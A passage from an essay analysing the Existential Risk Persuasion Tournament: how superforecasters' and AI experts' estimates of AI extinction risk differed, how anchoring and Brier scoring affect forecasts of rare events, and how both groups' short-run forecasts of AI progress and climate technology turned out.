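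XPT participants also had anchors. The background material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts and surveys, four of which gave exactly 5%. The others gave 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. One critic doubted that the experts had ended up close to 5% by coincidence, and suggested that they were subconsciously afraid to stray from that number. The critic suggested that superforecasters were better at resisting it and noticed that most of the estimates came from the effective altruism movement.

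That is possible, but a simpler explanation, offered by another commenter, is that the experts resembled the people who had produced the earlier estimates and would have given similar answers anyway. The experts' median also fell during the tournament, moving further from 5%.

The participant who had put AI extinction at 22% thought the anchors had instead lowered forecasts. This participant suspected that many people had taken Ord's 10% and a similar estimate by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written about AI risk, as the "doomer" position and didn't want to sound even crazier. Both effects could have occurred together, but lowering the highest forecasts would barely affect the median, because someone who says 10% instead of 30% is still above 3%. Raising the forecasts of people who would otherwise have said 1% could increase the median. If anchoring distorted the experts' published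 figure, it therefore more likely made it too high than too low.

An FRI employee, replying in a personal capacity to a reader of the announcement, said the size of the effect in the public survey had surprised the team. The employee thought the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. The reader agreed, but pointed out that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If switching to odds lowered superforecasters' answers a thousandfold and experts' ten-thousandfold, the medians for AI extinction would become about 1 in 263,000 and 1 in 333,000, and the gap between the groups would almost disappear.

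The tournament offers some evidence against an effect that large. The median superforecaster put AI extinction by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million, so having to answer in percentages evidently didn't stop superforecasters from giving tiny numbers. Their much higher figure for 2100 looks more like their judgement than a product of the format. But only a direct test on experts and superforecasters could show how much the format affected their answers.

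Asking the questions may also have affected the forecasts. In their 2022 plan, Karger and colleagues noted that people tend to ignore very small probabilities until a question draws attention to them, and then give them too much weight. One participant who dropped out early found it tedious to repeat the same scepticism for question after question about disaster and said the exercise felt "a bit like a push poll". The 2022 plan recommended practice with probabilities below 1%, a range that includes the superforecasters' figure for AI extinction but not the experts'. It also recommended logarithmic scoring, which distinguishes between small probabilities better than squared error does.

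Morris said FRI planned to test whether top forecasters could judge tiny probabilities without contradicting themselves, and whether they could do so accurately in simulated worlds where researchers know the right answer. It was also trying out comparisons, such as asking whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. A commenter urged FRI to find out whether the errors tend to be too high or too low, and suspected that people who believe 0.000001% often say 0.001%, but seldom the reverse.

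## Does a good short-run record make someone a better judge of AI risk?

Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-run political and economic questions, where a forecaster can usually start from a base rate, meaning how often something similar has happened before. Someone asked whether a government will fall this year, for example, can count how many fell in earlier years. There is no such base rate for human extinction from AI, so critics doubt that a good record on elections and wars makes a forecast of extinction more credible.

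FRI shared part of this doubt. When it published the AI forecasts, it warned that nobody had tested superforecasters over such long periods. It also saw little evidence that their accuracy extended to technical subjects like AI or to unprecedented events. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere (2023) called even excellent forecasters an "imperfect fit for long-term questions".

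One reader of FRI's results defended the superforecasters by pointing out that they had beaten the CIA at forecasting geopolitics, despite the agency's expertise. Another replied that expertise matters more for AI, because most people have followed wars and elections in the news all their lives, but until recently few had read anything about the technical side of AI safety. The defender answered that extinction by a rogue AI would require some kind of struggle with humanity, that predicting who would win is partly a geopolitical question, and that people who build AI systems have no special knowledge of how governments handle threats.

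That is a good reason to listen to superforecasters about what governments and armies would do. It is a weaker reason to listen to them about what the AI could do, which might decide the outcome. Every recorded war has had humans on both sides, so even the behavior of governments and armies in a war with an AI has no close precedent.

Another reader objected to how low some estimates were. FRI had sorted some participants into groups more and less concerned about AI, and the sceptical group's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million. The reader doubted that anyone could justify such a number "without a really good reference class", meaning a set of similar past cases. That is too strict as a general rule, since someone can also reach a tiny number by multiplying the probabilities of several unlikely steps. But people make mistakes in such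 reasoning. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the sceptics' reasoning is wrong, and the risk in that case is 1%, the overall risk is at least 1 in 100,000, ten times their figure.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

A forecaster's record is usually measured by a Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a 1% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 1% has an expected score of 0.01 × 0.99² + 0.99 × 0.01², or 0.0099, while one who says 0% has an expected score of 0.01 × 1², or 0.01. Treating a possible event as impossible here raises the expected score by only 0.0001 per question.

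The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that superforecasters score 0.081 on ForecastBench, the institute's test for comparing human and AI forecasters. If the experts' 3% for AI extinction were exactly right, answering 0.38% instead would worsen a forecaster's score on that question by about 0.0007 on average, less than a hundredth of 0.081. A superforecaster could make errors of this size on every rare event and still have an excellent record.

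The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor built a broader case on this weakness in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They describe three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. Car insurers use past cases. Asteroid researchers use a physical model to work out the frequency of huge impacts from thousands of small ones. Other forecasters can only point to their record of good judgement. There are no past cases of AI extinction and no reliable model of it, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a record helps either. They argue that few people would start preparing for aliens to land within a year just because someone with a fine record on elections predicted it.

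Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the scoring problem with two imaginary forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never forecasts below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one question in a hundred. On those questions, the cautious forecaster's Brier score is worse by at most 0.0001 on average, so the average difference across all questions is below one in a million. Luck affects the scores far more. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take about a trillion forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score, or about a hundred million with logarithmic scoring.

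The figure of a trillion questions assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so one may get a luckier set. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and a similar calculation gives roughly 100,000. That is still far too many to be practical, since FRI has so far scored 38 questions from the XPT.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't rely on these probabilities when considering costly policies such as restricting AI development. They suspect that even the superforecasters' estimates are far too high, but would trust them over the AI experts' because past research found that trained forecasters outperform specialists. This preference is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument, because that research concerns ordinary questions, and they had just argued that skill on those is little evidence of skill at forecasting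 extinction from AI.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), a reply by an employee of the public forecasting site Metaculus who had previously worked for FRI, argues that forecasts can be useful without a clear reference class. Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. Press commentary from the same weeks was divided on whether Russia would invade. But these forecasters could watch events unfold and had only weeks to wait, so the example is better evidence for revising forecasts as news arrives than for trusting a forecast for 2100.

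The reply also argues that people whom AI progress has repeatedly surprised deserve less trust when they dismiss AI as hype. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly think that a good record on AI milestones is evidence about later milestones. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert judgement may be the best evidence available, but argues that policymakers don't have to ask for it as a probability.

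### What happened to the short-run forecasts

Alexander noticed an early miss in 2023. FRI had asked how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by the end of 2024. The superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was $65 million, but OpenAI's GPT-4 already seemed to have cost about $60 million. One reader cautioned that when a quantity is rising, low forecasts fail sooner than high ones, so early results tend to favour whoever expected more. But in the interview Rodriguez and Harris published in September 2024, Karger said he expected both medians to prove too low, with the superforecasters' further off.

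The experts did little better on how fast spending would grow. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares both groups' forecasts with estimates from Epoch, a research group that tracks AI. Epoch's range was 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters' was 6% to 11% and the experts' was 6% to 20%. Spending takes more than six years to double at 11% a year, but about 13 months at 91%.

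Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, had been commissioning forecasts of AI test scores since 2021. His *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt 2023) compared the XPT's predictions for 2024 with newer Metaculus forecasts. Superforecasters had given a range of scores for MATH, a set of competition math problems, and saw only a 5% chance of AI beating the top of that range. Metaculus forecasters now put that chance at 25%. They put the chance of AI beating the top of the superforecasters' range for MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, at 50%. For the AI experts' ranges, they put the chances at 15% for MATH and 30% for MMLU. Both groups had probably been overconfident, the superforecasters more so.

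In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute released *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the first full scoring of the tournament's forecasts. It covered 38 of 172 questions, a total that apparently counts each date for the same topic as a separate question. The table shows the probability each group had given to the AI progress that later occurred.

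| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts gave the actual results about two and a half times as much probability. Multiplying the ratios for the four results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that assumes the results are independent, and most of them reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. The results are still evidence that the experts understood AI progress better, but the strength of that evidence is closer to 2.5 to 1 than to 65 to 1.

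The climate results weaken the case that special insight explains the experts' advantage on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. This pattern would fit a general tendency among specialists to expect fast progress in their own subject.

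Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, too little to rule out chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly, which were easy for these algorithms to predict. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not clearly beat the trend algorithm.

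Accuracy on the short-run questions did not correlate with participants' views of long-run risk, so it supports neither the superforecasters' low estimates nor the experts' high ones. The comparison is also a weak test, because people who disagreed about extinction had often agreed about the short-run questions. Karger had predicted "muddled" results a year earlier, and he called it "completely wishful thinking" to suppose that two years of outcomes would reveal who was right.

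Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI since the XPT. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd, a writer on AI, also took part in LEAP, a newer FRI panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but AI reached 94% by September.

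Although the experts are ahead, they have also underestimated AI progress. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these in September 2026. Earlier that summer, leading human forecasters, and AI systems that forecast ordinary events as well as the best humans, had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem in 2026 at only 5%. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work well elsewhere seem to fail. Some forecasting experts don't agree that there is a special problem, but the results show that someone can be excellent at ordinary questions and still be poor at predicting AI progress.

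### From faster progress to extinction

If superforecasters underestimated AI progress, that is a good reason to doubt any of their low extinction estimates that depended on slow progress. This may apply to those of McCluskey's colleagues who saw recent advances as hype. But FRI's survey after the tournament suggests that slow progress wasn't the main reason for most superforecasters' low estimates.

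When told to assume AGI by 2070, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or something equally transformative, superforecasters gave a median 1% chance of extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave 6%. The same respondents had earlier given medians of 0.225% and 2% for AI extinction. So even when assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters gave a lower median than the experts had given without that assumption.

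The assumption of AGI may have had even less effect than these figures suggest, because the survey asked about extinction from any cause. During the tournament, the median estimates of that risk were 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts of all kinds, the same as in the survey. If participants took the survey's question literally, the assumption may hardly have changed their estimates, but if they took it to be about AI, the superforecasters' estimate more than quadrupled.

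On the other hand, AGI "by 2070" could mean AGI in 2070, which leaves only 30 years before the 2100 deadline. Someone who now expects AGI around 2030 has to consider 70 years of possible danger. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 3% when FRI extended the deadline to 2200, so an earlier arrival could push their estimate for 2100 above 1%.

Some commenters also used the survey to work out when superforecasters expected AGI, but the method they used works for individuals, not for medians. If AI can cause extinction only after AGI arrives, a person's estimate of AI extinction should equal their probability of AGI multiplied by their estimate of extinction given AGI. Dividing the median estimate of AI extinction, 0.225%, by the median estimate given AGI, 1%, gives a 22.5% chance of AGI by 2070, which struck readers as strangely low. An example with three imaginary forecasters shows why this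 calculation fails.

| Forecaster | AGI by 2070 | Extinction if AGI arrives | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| B | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| C | 5% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Median | 50% | 1% | 0.2% |

Dividing the last two medians gives a 20% chance of AGI, although the median forecaster gave 50% and none of the forecasters gave 20%. The division is even less reliable because the survey switches from extinction caused by AI to extinction from any cause.

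FRI also asked about AGI directly, and the superforecasters' median probability of AGI by 2070 was 13%. The readers were right that superforecasters thought AGI unlikely by then, although they couldn't have inferred this from their calculation. The forecasts depended heavily on the definition. When FRI asked about an "advanced AI" that met a list of abilities, the superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. Many superforecasters evidently expected very capable machines but doubted that these would soon replace human labour.

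The two groups disagreed even more about the economy. Karger said in the 2024 interview that AI experts saw a 25% chance of world economic output growing by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters saw a chance of 2% to 3%. He thought this helped explain their different views of risk, because people can expect rapid technical progress and still think society will absorb it gradually. FRI also compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found little difference in their short-run forecasts.

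The benchmark results therefore mostly test the part of the argument on which the groups disagreed least. They show that superforecasters underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve. Their expectations about its effects on society have held up better so far. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by late 2026, and there have been none. This doesn't rule out upheaval by 2100, but underestimating AI's progress on mathematics tests doesn't show that the superforecasters were wrong about its effects on society.

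### Which group deserves more trust?

In the same interview, Karger declined to choose between the superforecasters and the experts. He said that the superforecasters' record is a reason to trust them in ordinary times, and that people who think AI is changing too fast for outsiders to follow have a reason to prefer the experts. He also warned against assuming that the truth lies between the two medians, because both groups could be wrong in the same direction. For instance, if people can't tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance, both medians might be far too high.

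Self-selection could have biased either group. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't join because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks, so those who did take part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. Some of the most worried experts may also have stayed away because they preferred to work on reducing the risks.

Treating each group as having one view also hides how much its members disagreed, so deciding to trust the experts doesn't settle which estimate to accept. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the lowest quarter of AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, which is below the median superforecaster's 0.38%. The highest quarter put it at 12% or more.

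Karger advised trying both groups' numbers in any decision that depends on them. If 0.3% and 3% lead to the same choice, it doesn't matter which group is right, but if they lead to different choices, the decision-maker should be less confident in either.

FRI is now trying to identify people with strong records on AI, which should be more informative than records on elections. The XPT questions that resolve in 2030 may also separate the groups better than the first 38 did. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. Others cover employment in rich countries and the share of the American economy from software and information services. The groups' different expectations about society should start to matter on these questions.
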